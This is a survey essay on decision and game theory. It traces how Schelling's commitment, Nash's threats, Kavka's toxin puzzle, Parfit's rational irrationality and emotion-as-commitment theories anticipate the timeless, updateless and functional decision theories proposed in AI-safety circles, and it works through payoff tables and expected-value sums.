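# Precursors of the AI-safety community's decision theory: commitment, superrationality, constrained maximization, resolute choice and program equilibrium

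## The prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem and the theories that came later

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Game theory extends this to situations in which the result depends on the choices of several agents. Both fields have standard answers to problems in which agents resemble or predict one another, but agents who follow those answers often get less than agents who ignore them. Around 2009, a group of writers on AI safety, publishing mainly on the website LessWrong, proposed new decision theories meant to remove this disadvantage.

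Much of the material predates the AI-safety community's theories. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the 1950s about the advantage of limiting one's own options. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defended agents who keep to a cooperative disposition or plan even when departing from it would benefit them, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games between programs that read each other's code. To judge how close these ideas come to the later theories, a reader needs some familiarity with two puzzles, the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, and with the difference between assessing an act, a disposition and a plan.

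### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Two players choose separately whether to cooperate or to defect. Each cares only about his or her own payoff, and they play once. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, set the payoffs, in dollars, as follows, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

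If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. It is also better on average, whatever the probability q that the other player cooperates. Cooperating yields 3q on average and defecting yields 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is larger by 1 + q. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

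The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument requires each player to know only his or her own payoffs. Neither has to assume that the other is rational. But the argument uses the same q for both options, and much of the later dispute is about whether a player who faces a copy of himself may use the same q for both. Hofstadter thought he may not, and held that equally rational players in the same position should choose the option that is best if all choose alike, a rule he called superrationality.

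Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only his or her own. In the table, either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting from mutual cooperation. If only one player cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Under mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. An equilibrium only has to be stable in this sense, so it may be bad for every player.

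Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues did not settle into steady defection, and Flood and Dresher thought the game counted against the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games. John Nash, who had introduced the equilibrium concept, replied that play over many rounds does not show what would be rational in a single one. The difference matters here because players in a long series can punish defection in later rounds, so ordinary self-interest can support cooperation. Any reason to cooperate in a one-shot game has to come from something other than ordinary self-interest.

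### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other, which is opaque, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the chooser would take both.

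| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box alone** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The chooser's four payoffs in Newcomb's problem are ranked in the same order as a player's in the prisoner's dilemma, with taking both boxes corresponding to defecting. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are essentially the same problem, with the other prisoner in the predictor's role.

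Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of the 1960s, judges an act by how good the news would be that one had done it. It weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) sets out the sums:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

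EDT therefore favours one box by a wide margin, and it would still favour one box with any predictor whose accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out this threshold for themselves when the magazine ran the puzzle.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause. The predictor has already acted, so nothing the chooser does now can change what the box contains. Let p be the probability that the box is full. Taking it alone is worth $1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, so the difference is $1,000 for any p. This is the same dominance argument as in the prisoner's dilemma, with p held constant across the two options as q was.

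Nozick, whose reply to readers fills most of Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), stressed that defenders of two boxes expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both. They do not hope to outwit the predictor. Of the first 148 letters to the magazine, 89 favoured one box and 37 both. Professional philosophers lean the other way. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

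Nozick had a case against EDT, even though it recommends one-boxing and one-boxers get rich. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards the scholarly life. The son would somewhat prefer to be an academic, but he reasons that choosing scholarship would be a sign that he has the gene, so he becomes a baseball player. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice of career cannot change who the father was. Later writers usually discuss a version in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Simple EDT advises against smoking in that case, while CDT gives no reason to abstain.

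Defenders of EDT reply that an agent who already feels the inclination to smoke learns nothing more about his genes from smoking, an argument known as the "tickle defence". But Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that an EDT agent who reasons this way also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They and others wanted a single rule that recommends both taking one box and smoking.

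The two theories also recommend different choices in the prisoner's dilemma when the players are psychological twins. Suppose each expects the other to make the same choice with probability r. By EDT, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), or 5 − 4r, so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7, about 71%. A causal theorist defects whatever the value of r. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with one's twin "auspicious but not efficacious".

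### Acts, dispositions and plans

EDT and CDT both assess single acts, while much of the earlier literature assessed something else. Parfit's hitchhiker, a case named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates the difference. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he agrees to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the agreement. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

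We can first evaluate the act of paying by itself. The traveller is already safe at the cash machine, so paying now gains him nothing. CDT therefore implies that he should keep the money. EDT implies the same, because he already knows that he has been saved.

A disposition is a settled tendency to choose in a certain way, and it can be worth having for reasons other than the acts it leads to. A traveller with a tendency to pay can sincerely promise to do so, and he expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, which is $10,990. A traveller with a tendency to keep the money expects to lose $990,000, because the driver nearly always recognizes that he won't pay. The tendency to pay is clearly the better one to have, but this doesn't settle whether paying is rational. One can hold that the traveller is lucky to have this tendency and still makes a mistake each time he pays.

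Someone who assesses plans denies that paying is a mistake. In the desert, the traveller's best plan that the driver would believe was to take the ride and then pay. The traveller adopted that plan, nothing unforeseen has happened since, and carrying it out now means paying.

A change to the story shows how dispositions differ from plans. If the traveller is unconscious when the driver finds him, and she goes by what his neighbours have told her about his character, his disposition still saves him, but he has made no plan to carry out at the cash machine. The most radical of the later theories, however, also counts the plan he would have made if he had been able to.

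### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had mentioned his unpublished "timeless decision theory" (TDT) for some time before outlining it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* in August 2009. He began with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on one display knows what the other shows because both calculators carry out the same computation, even though neither influences the other. An agent and an accurate simulation of it are related in the same way. A timeless agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of the computation it shares with its copies and predictors, so it expects a predictor's simulation to choose as it does. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) argued at length that such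 an agent takes one box and can cooperate with a similar agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, while making the same choice as CDT in cases like the smoking lesion.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, set out updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009, some days before Yudkowsky's outline. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation. Dai's example was counterfactual mugging, a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100, and on tails it pays the agent $10,000 if it foresaw that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, if the predictor is reliable.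 The updateless agent therefore pays, even if nobody told it about the game beforehand and it never promised anything. Dai revised the theory in 2010 so that the agent compares whole policies at once. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) described an agent of this kind, which computes the expected utility of implementing each possible mapping from inputs to outputs, then responds to the input it receives with the output that the best mapping assigns.

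In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to academic philosophers as a rival to EDT and CDT. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. In a causal graph, CDT evaluates an option by setting the variable for the physical act and tracing its effects. FDT sets the variable for the function's output instead, which changes everything that depends on that output, including an accurate prediction made yesterday. In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, FDT values taking one box at $990,000 and taking both at $11,000, the same figures as EDT. The FDT agent also smokes, because a lesion does not compute anyone's decision, and pays the driver in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet knows how to work out in general which things depend on a function's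 output, and call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a more basic objection, which again concerns whether to judge the act or the disposition. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) he describes FDT as measuring the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good the pattern is for the agent, whereas he thinks an agent who can see the $1,000,000 is rational to take the other $1,000 as well.

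All three theories were meant partly for machines. Dai's post begins by asking the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code. Yudkowsky wanted a new theory partly because a self-modifying AI built on CDT would rewrite itself to stop using CDT. The puzzles are less far-fetched for such agents than for people, because anyone with a program's code can copy it exactly and run it in advance to see what it will do.

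That setting was unusual in philosophy, and it makes the theories look newer than their parts may be. This raises the questions of which ideas had already been published before 2008, and who pointed that out and when. The second question needs separate evidence, because a writer can arrive at an old idea independently, or know the earlier work and cite only some of it. Yudkowsky names Hofstadter's superrationality in the abstract of his 2010 paper, and the 2017 paper lists Gauthier among those who had explored similar ideas.

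## Threats and binding commitments in bargaining theory, 1950 to 1977

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller would be better off if a court could make him pay. He would lose the option of keeping his $1,000, but the driver would then have a reason to take him to the city. During the 1950s, game theorists and economists worked out why having fewer options can help. They were more interested in threats than promises, and took many of their examples from wage talks and the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union.

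### Nash's binding threats

Nash's theory of bargaining concerns two people who can both gain by agreeing but want to share the gain differently. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived a solution in two ways, from axioms that any solution should satisfy and from a model of the negotiation. The solution maximizes the product of the players' gains over what each would have if the talks failed. If two people can divide $100 and get nothing without an agreement, each receives $50.

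Nash's 1953 version of the paper covers situations in which the players can threaten each other. Each player first announces what he will do if they fail to agree. They then make their demands, and if the demands are incompatible, both carry out their threats. If one player threatens an act that would cost him $10 and the other player $30, failure to agree would now leave them at −$10 and −$30. The product of their gains is then largest when the threatener gets $60 and the other gets $40, since each is $70 above that point. The threat earns him an extra $10, although he never carries it out.

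Once the talks have failed, however, carrying out the threat costs him $10 and gains him nothing. An opponent who knew he was free to drop the threat would ignore it. Nash therefore assumed that something like an umpire compels the players to do what they threatened. His theory identifies which threats are worth making if such an umpire exists, but doesn't explain where real bargainers would find one. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, note that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two players meet repeatedly, but Nash's players bargain only once.

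### Schelling on commitment

Thomas Schelling studied how people bind themselves when there is no umpire. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and that he then saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Schelling (1956) stated the idea as a paradox in *An Essay on Bargaining*: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

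His main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to him, so bluffing is useless. Suppose that the seller would accept anything above $15,000 and is holding out for $19,000. Their gains, in thousands of dollars with the buyer's first, are then:

| | Seller agrees to $16,000 | Seller insists on $19,000 |
|---|---|---|
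| **Buyer insists on $16,000** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Buyer agrees to $19,000** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

The zeros stand for no sale. Each side would rather give way than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so the table doesn't determine the price. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would then leave him with −4 instead of 1. The bet lowers one of his payoffs and raises none, yet it gets him his best outcome in the table, because a seller who knows about it can only choose between selling for a payoff of 1 and not selling for a payoff of 0.

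The seller can defend himself by committing to $19,000 first, or by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The buyer therefore needs a third party whom the seller can't easily reach. If both sides commit themselves by letter and the letters cross, there is no sale, and Schelling thought that fear of such a stalemate might deter people from making commitments. He also found it remarkable that there is no simple, universal way to make a commitment. People have to improvise with whatever their circumstances offer. Union leaders stir up their members until the leaders can no longer accept a lower wage, and governments negotiate under laws that their legislatures will not have time to change.

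### Threats and promises

A commitment like the buyer's fixes what one will do, whereas a threat fixes how one will respond to what someone else does. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) analysed a game of the following form, in which the victim moves first. Numbers here replace his letters for the losses from punishment.

| | Threatener | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim complies** | 1 | 0 |
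| **Victim resists, threatener accepts it** | 0 | 1 |
| **Victim resists, threatener punishes** | −10 | −4 |

If the threatener has bound himself to punish resistance, the victim gets 0 by complying and −4 by resisting, so he complies. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had written in their 1957 textbook on game theory that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the victim more than the threatener. That condition fits Nash's game, in which a threat helps the threatener by changing the outcome the players fall back to if they fail to agree. Schelling denied that it holds in general. In the game above, the victim compares only his own two payoffs, so the 10 that the threatener would lose by punishing him makes no difference once the threatener is bound.

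Weakness can also protect the victim, since making one of his outcomes worse can improve his result. If complying would ruin him, so that his payoff in the first row were −5 instead of 0, he would prefer the punishment. A threatener who knew this would have no reason to make the threat, and the victim would get 1.

A promise binds a person to do something that someone else wants. Schelling remarked that textbooks list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation, which sounds odd until one sees that nobody would lend to a borrower who could not be sued. His starkest case is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The 1960 book has a game with this structure:

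| | Prisoner | Kidnapper |
|---|---|---|
| **Kidnapper does not release him** | 0 | 0 |
| **Kidnapper releases him, prisoner informs** | 2 | −1 |
| **Kidnapper releases him, prisoner stays silent** | 1 | 1 |

The kidnapper and the prisoner both prefer the third row to the first. But once free, the prisoner would do better by informing, so the kidnapper does not let him go. The prisoner needs to give up the option of informing, which is worth 2 to him. Schelling suggested that he might confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he had nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

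The traveller in the desert has the same problem as the prisoner, and so do both players in the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling's remedy for the dilemma was a pair of enforceable promises, because the players move simultaneously and a single promise would only leave whoever made it open to exploitation. Where the law will not enforce promises, he proposed splitting the exchange into many small steps, though this turns a one-shot game into a series of games. For example, two people who have each agreed to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does can give a little at a time, so that neither risks more than one instalment.

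### Threats that leave something to chance

Some threats are too terrible to make credibly, and even a credible threat may fail because the victim misunderstands it or is too stubborn to heed it. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of punishment rather than certain punishment. If the threatener punishes resistance with probability q, a victim who resists in the threat game above expects (1 − q) − 4q = 1 − 5q. Complying gives him 0, so he does better to comply whenever q is above 1/5.

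Suppose there is a 10% chance that the victim will resist whatever the threat. A threat of certain punishment is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1, to the threatener, who would do better to make no threat and get 0. A threat to punish with probability 1/4 is still enough to sway an attentive victim, and it is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 10, or 0.65.

The threatener still has to be unable to back out. If he could choose freely after the victim had resisted, he would refuse a one-in-four chance of losing 10, just as he would refuse the certain loss. Schelling therefore looked for risks that the threatener does not fully control. A man in a rowing boat cannot credibly threaten to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, but he can rock the boat and risk capsizing it. Schelling thought that limited war between nuclear powers worked similarly, because it raised the chance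 of a general war that neither side would choose. He described brinkmanship as stepping onto a slope that gets steeper, where one side may slip despite its best efforts and drag the other down too.

He also imagined a box with a roulette wheel inside that would have a known chance of starting a total war each day until the Russians met his demands. At 1% a week, a rate he mentions for illustration, the chance of war within a year is about 41%, so the method only makes sense if the other side can comply quickly.

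### Ellsberg on blackmail and madness

In 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, then a Junior Fellow at Harvard, gave a series of public lectures in Boston called "The Art of Coercion". *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a reprint of his 10 March lecture, describes a game in which the victim may resist or comply and the threatener may accept or punish. It lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. He can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the threatener, or appear irrational, which Ellsberg said Hitler had managed by actually being irrational.

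The calculation with q helps explain why the last two methods can work. A victim will comply if he thinks the chance of punishment is more than one in five, so the threatener does not have to convince him that punishment is certain. Because success depends on what the victim believes about payoffs and risks, Ellsberg concluded that blackmail is an art and that logic alone cannot settle how to do it.

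Another lecture in the series, "The Political Uses of Madness", dealt with Hitler's exploitation of his reputation for irrationality. The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* reports that in his fourth lecture Ellsberg traced the decision to abandon Czechoslovakia to Hitler's determination to make good his threats of war. Schelling had made a related point with the example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is, so people have a reason to want to be obstinate rather than just appear so. Parfit later used one of Schelling's examples, a robbery, to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

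Appearing mad can weaken a threat, though. Schelling observed that a threat of destruction deters only if it comes with an implicit promise to hold back if the victim complies, and a threatener who seems mad enough to punish even if it badly harms him may not seem reliable enough to keep that promise.

### Working backwards from the last move

Nash equilibrium by itself does not rule out empty threats. In the threat game, suppose the threatener's strategy is to punish resistance and the victim's is to comply. The victim would lose 4 by resisting, so he has no reason to change. The threatener has no reason to change either, since he already gets 1, his best result. These strategies are an equilibrium even if nothing binds the threatener, because the victim never resists, so the threatener never has to carry out the punishment.

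Reinhard Selten, a German economist, introduced a stricter test in 1965. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, gave it the name it now has, subgame perfection. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onwards, and the players' strategies have to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In a short game one can apply the test by starting at the end:

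1. The victim has resisted. The threatener gets 0 if he accepts this and −10 if he punishes, so he accepts.
2. The victim foresees this. He gets 1 by resisting and 0 by complying, so he resists.

The threat has no effect, and the result is 0 for the threatener and 1 for the victim. The threat works if the threatener must pay a forfeit of 11 to a third party whenever he lets resistance go unpunished. Letting it go would then cost him 11 and punishing it would cost him 10, so he would punish. The victim foresees this and complies, so the threatener never pays the forfeit.

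Rasmusen's textbook chapter "Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information" (2005) applies the same reasoning to meritless lawsuits. A plaintiff who would lose money by going to trial cannot credibly threaten to do so. But if he pays his lawyer a nonrefundable fee in advance, going to trial costs him nothing more, and the defendant has a reason to settle.

Selten also pointed out that the normal form of a game, which lists complete strategies and their payoffs, does not show whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. Each player picks a whole plan once, and "punish if he resists" can look like a good plan. To pass Selten's test, a player must still want to carry out his part of the plan at each later point. Someone who assesses plans as they looked at the start has no reason to accept this test, so adopting it already means taking a side in the dispute about whether the traveller should pay.

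### A planner who cannot bind the future

Commitment can be useful even without an opponent to threaten. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found that a government that wants only what is best for society can also benefit from it. Suppose society would prefer people not to build houses on a flood plain, but would want dams if the houses were there. If the government could commit itself never to build the dams, nobody would live on the plain. But people know that it will protect any houses they build, so they build them, and the government then pays for the dams. A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

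They proved the point for two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S the social objective. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on π₂ as well as on π₁. A government that picks π₂ in the second period takes x₁ as given and chooses π₂ so that

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

But π₂ also affected x₁, through what people expected. A government that could settle π₂ at the start would add this effect to the left-hand side:

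∂x₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁).

Unless the extra term is zero, the policy that is best at the start is no longer best in the second period. Kydland and Prescott called a policy consistent if it is the best choice at each point given what has already happened, and showed that such a policy is generally not optimal.

Their best-known application is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5%, each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point, and society's loss is the unemployment rate plus a quarter of the square of inflation. Whatever inflation people expect, a government free to choose will pick 2%. People therefore expect 2%, unemployment stays at 5%, and the loss is 6. A government bound to zero inflation would also have 5% unemployment, but with a loss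 of only 5. A government that merely announced zero inflation could not reach this result, because if people believed the announcement, it could cut the loss to 4 by choosing 2% inflation instead.

Kydland and Prescott said that a policymaker who acts consistently is hard to fault, since he takes the whole future into account. They argued that his policies can still be suboptimal because no mechanism makes future policymakers consider how expectations of their policies affect people's decisions now.

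### The need for an outside device

All of these writers assumed that a rational agent needs something beyond his own decision to hold him to a threat or promise that he would later prefer to drop. Nash supplied an umpire, Schelling looked for forfeits, agents, reputations and uncontrolled risks, and Kydland and Prescott wanted institutional rules. Without such a device, the agent drops the threat or promise when the time comes to carry it out, and others who know he is rational expect him to.

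The argument for this assumption is that the payoffs already include everything the agent cares about, including any enjoyment of revenge or concern for his reputation in later dealings. If punishing is still the worse option, he has no motive to do it. Schelling allowed that a truly vengeful person can make threats that a calm one cannot, but on this view such a person has different payoffs.

By the same reasoning, Parfit's traveller will not pay the driver unless something, such as a court, compels him. McClennen rejects the first step of this argument. In his account of resolute choice, which amounts to commitment without a device, having adopted a plan can itself give a rational agent a reason to carry it out.

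## When it pays to be disposed to act irrationally, 1978 to 1988

Schelling's bargainers relied mostly on external constraints to hold them to their threats and promises. From the late 1970s, philosophers asked whether an agent could instead commit himself by forming an intention or acquiring a character trait that would make him do what he would otherwise avoid. This might make him better off, but he would have a good reason to become someone who acts against his own reasons. Philosophers disagreed about whether his later acts would be rational.

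### Kavka on deterrence

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. It can't rely on a bluff, because leaks or spies would probably expose it. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. The nation therefore has very strong reasons to form an intention that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out.

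For example, suppose a nation would lose 100 from an attack and a further 20 from retaliating, counting everything it cares about. Without the intention to retaliate, the chance of an attack is 10%, so the expected loss is 10. With the intention, the chance falls to 1% and the expected loss is 0.01 × 120, or 1.2, so forming the intention is much better. Yet once an attack has happened, retaliating only raises the loss from 100 to 120.

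Kavka put his conclusions mainly in terms of right and wrong. It can be right to intend to do something that one knows would be wrong. But a rational and morally good agent cannot form that intention, because he would have to be disposed to act against what he regards as conclusive reasons. It can therefore be right for him to try to corrupt himself, for instance through re-education that leaves him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Strategists had already suggested giving control of a punishment to people eager to inflict it, or to an automatic machine, and Kavka pointed out that one's own future self could serve the same purpose.

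He traced the conflict to a peculiarity of intentions. A deliberately formed intention is both the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the intended act, and one can assess it as part of either. The two assessments usually agree, but they can conflict when the intention has effects of its own. For example, a small country may deter a larger one by being disposed to resist any invasion, even where resistance would be suicidal. Ordinary self-interest can make it rational for the country to form the intention to resist but irrational to carry it out, so the paradox concerns rationality as well as morality.

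An obvious objection is that bluffing would be easier than corrupting oneself. Kavka replied that a defender can do both, trying to acquire the intention while planning to keep bluffing if he fails. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis listed other possible reasons against forming the intention, such as the risk or the damage to relations between the two sides. These considerations make real cases of the paradox rarer, but they don't resolve it when it arises.

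### The toxin puzzle

If a nation's intention to retaliate deters an attack, the nation never has to act on it. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) presented a case in which you still have to decide whether to act after the intention has worked. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you do. If you have the intention, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m., and you are then free to change your mind about drinking.

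Suppose a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000. The possible results are:

| | Scanner found the intention | Scanner found no intention |
|---|---|---|
| **Drink the toxin** | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| **Leave it alone** | $1,000,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon the scan is over, and not drinking the toxin is better by $10,000 in either column. As in Newcomb's problem, the better act seems to go with the worse result, and Kavka describes someone who tries several ways to escape this.

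1. You plan to collect the money and not drink. But then you don't intend to drink at midnight, so you get nothing.
2. You decide that a million is worth a day's illness, so you will drink. But you know that you will either have the money by 10 a.m. or not, and drinking can't affect that.
3. You decide to intend to drink and then change your mind after midnight. But someone who plans to change his mind does not have the intention.
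4. You look for a commitment of Schelling's kind, such as a contract to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or a hitman to kill you. The billionaire's contract rules out such incentives, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.
5. You look for evidence that earlier winners were the people who drank, which might make drinking seem necessary for the money. Your nephew, a private investigator, finds that nobody has had the offer before, or that past winners drank less often than past losers.

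Kavka thought you could not form the intention by muttering "I will drink that toxin" over and over as midnight approaches, because an intention is a disposition to act based on reasons for the act, not a command you give yourself. The million-dollar reward gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. He compared this with belief. A large reward for believing something is not evidence that it is true, and you can't come to believe it just by wanting to.

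Treating the puzzle as an ordinary calculation has not removed the difficulty. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but he regards the action it recommends as irrational and the model as useless to a rational player. Kavka's explanation assumes that you will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes. Someone who thought that settling on a plan was itself a reason to carry it out could form the intention to drink, and would end up with $990,000.

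### Parfit's stranded driver and armed robbery

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked whether cases like these refute the self-interest theory, the theory that each person's supremely rational aim is for his own life to go as well as possible. He called someone "never self-denying" if that person never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and argued that this disposition can be bad for the person even if he never makes a mistake.

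Parfit makes this point with a case that later writers adapted as Parfit's hitchhiker. In the original, a man's car breaks down at midnight in the desert, and he promises the only other driver a great reward for taking him home. He can't lie convincingly, since a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he knows that he is never self-denying. He therefore knows that he won't pay once he is home. The driver knows this too, so he spends the night in the desert.

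Parfit argued that the man cannot get home simply by deciding to keep his promise, because he cannot decide to do something that he knows he will not do. To decide to pay, he must already believe that he is sometimes self-denying. This is close to Kavka's point about the toxin, but Parfit was more interested in what would happen if the man could change his character.

Under the self-interest theory, he should become trustworthy, because that would get him home. The theory also implies that he would then act irrationally each time he kept a promise against his own interest. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, because the theory's aim is for people to make their lives go well, and being rational may not be the best way to do that.

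He defended this with a case he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A man breaks into a house and orders the owner to open a safe full of gold, threatening to shoot the owner's children one by one unless he gets it within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the owner hands over the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family so that nobody can describe his car. If the owner refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious. But the owner has read Schelling and has a drug at hand that makes him extremely irrational for a short time. He drinks some and is soon reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. Threats and torture no longer work on him, so the robber can only flee.

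The owner might hurt himself or his children while drugged, but this risk is much smaller than the one he faced before. Parfit concluded that taking the drug is rational on any plausible theory, but that the owner's acts under its influence are still irrational. He called this "rational irrationality".

Gauthier, who holds that a rational disposition makes the acts it produces rational, objected that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats are pointless. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changed the case to meet this objection. The robber now sees the owner take the drug and knows what it does, so the owner does not need to demonstrate his madness. Yet under the drug's influence he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. His drugged state still protects him, but burning the manuscripts only does harm, and it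 is very hard to see how that could be rational.

### Emotions as commitments

Even without such a drug, most people have feelings that lead them to act against their material interests. In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), the economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed that such feelings can make threats and promises credible. The economist Robert Frank developed the idea in the same year and in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli 2017) traces the theory to Schelling's work on commitment. Hirshleifer and Frank added the evolutionary explanation that people have some of their emotions because ancestors who were known to have them did better.

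In Schelling's threat game, anger could replace the forfeit. If leaving resistance unpunished would feel as bad to the threatener as losing 11, he will punish it. A victim who can see this complies, and the threatener gets 1. Guilt can support promises in the same way. Schelling's kidnapper could safely release a prisoner if he could see that the prisoner's guilt about informing would outweigh the gain from it. Pride can protect a bargainer if others can see that he would rather lose a deal than accept an insulting share.

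The emotion has to be visible, though. Hirshleifer (1993) pointed out in *The Affections and the Passions* that emotional people can survive in competition with self-interested ones only if their emotions bring them material gains as well as satisfaction. In the threat game, an angry threatener gains 1 if the victim notices his anger and gives in. If the victim doesn't notice, he resists, and the threatener loses 10 by punishing him. If victims notice the anger with probability v, the angry threatener gets v − 10(1 − v), or 11v − 10, on average. A calm threatener gets 0, so anger is an advantage only if victims notice it more than ten times in eleven.

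In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) made the same point about honesty. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a person known to blush has a great advantage where others need to trust him. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells Frank's example of two friends who are considering opening a restaurant together, where each could cheat the other. A partner who would feel too guilty to cheat is valuable if he can be identified. Parfit's stranded driver already blushes when he lies, so a conscience would be enough to get him home.

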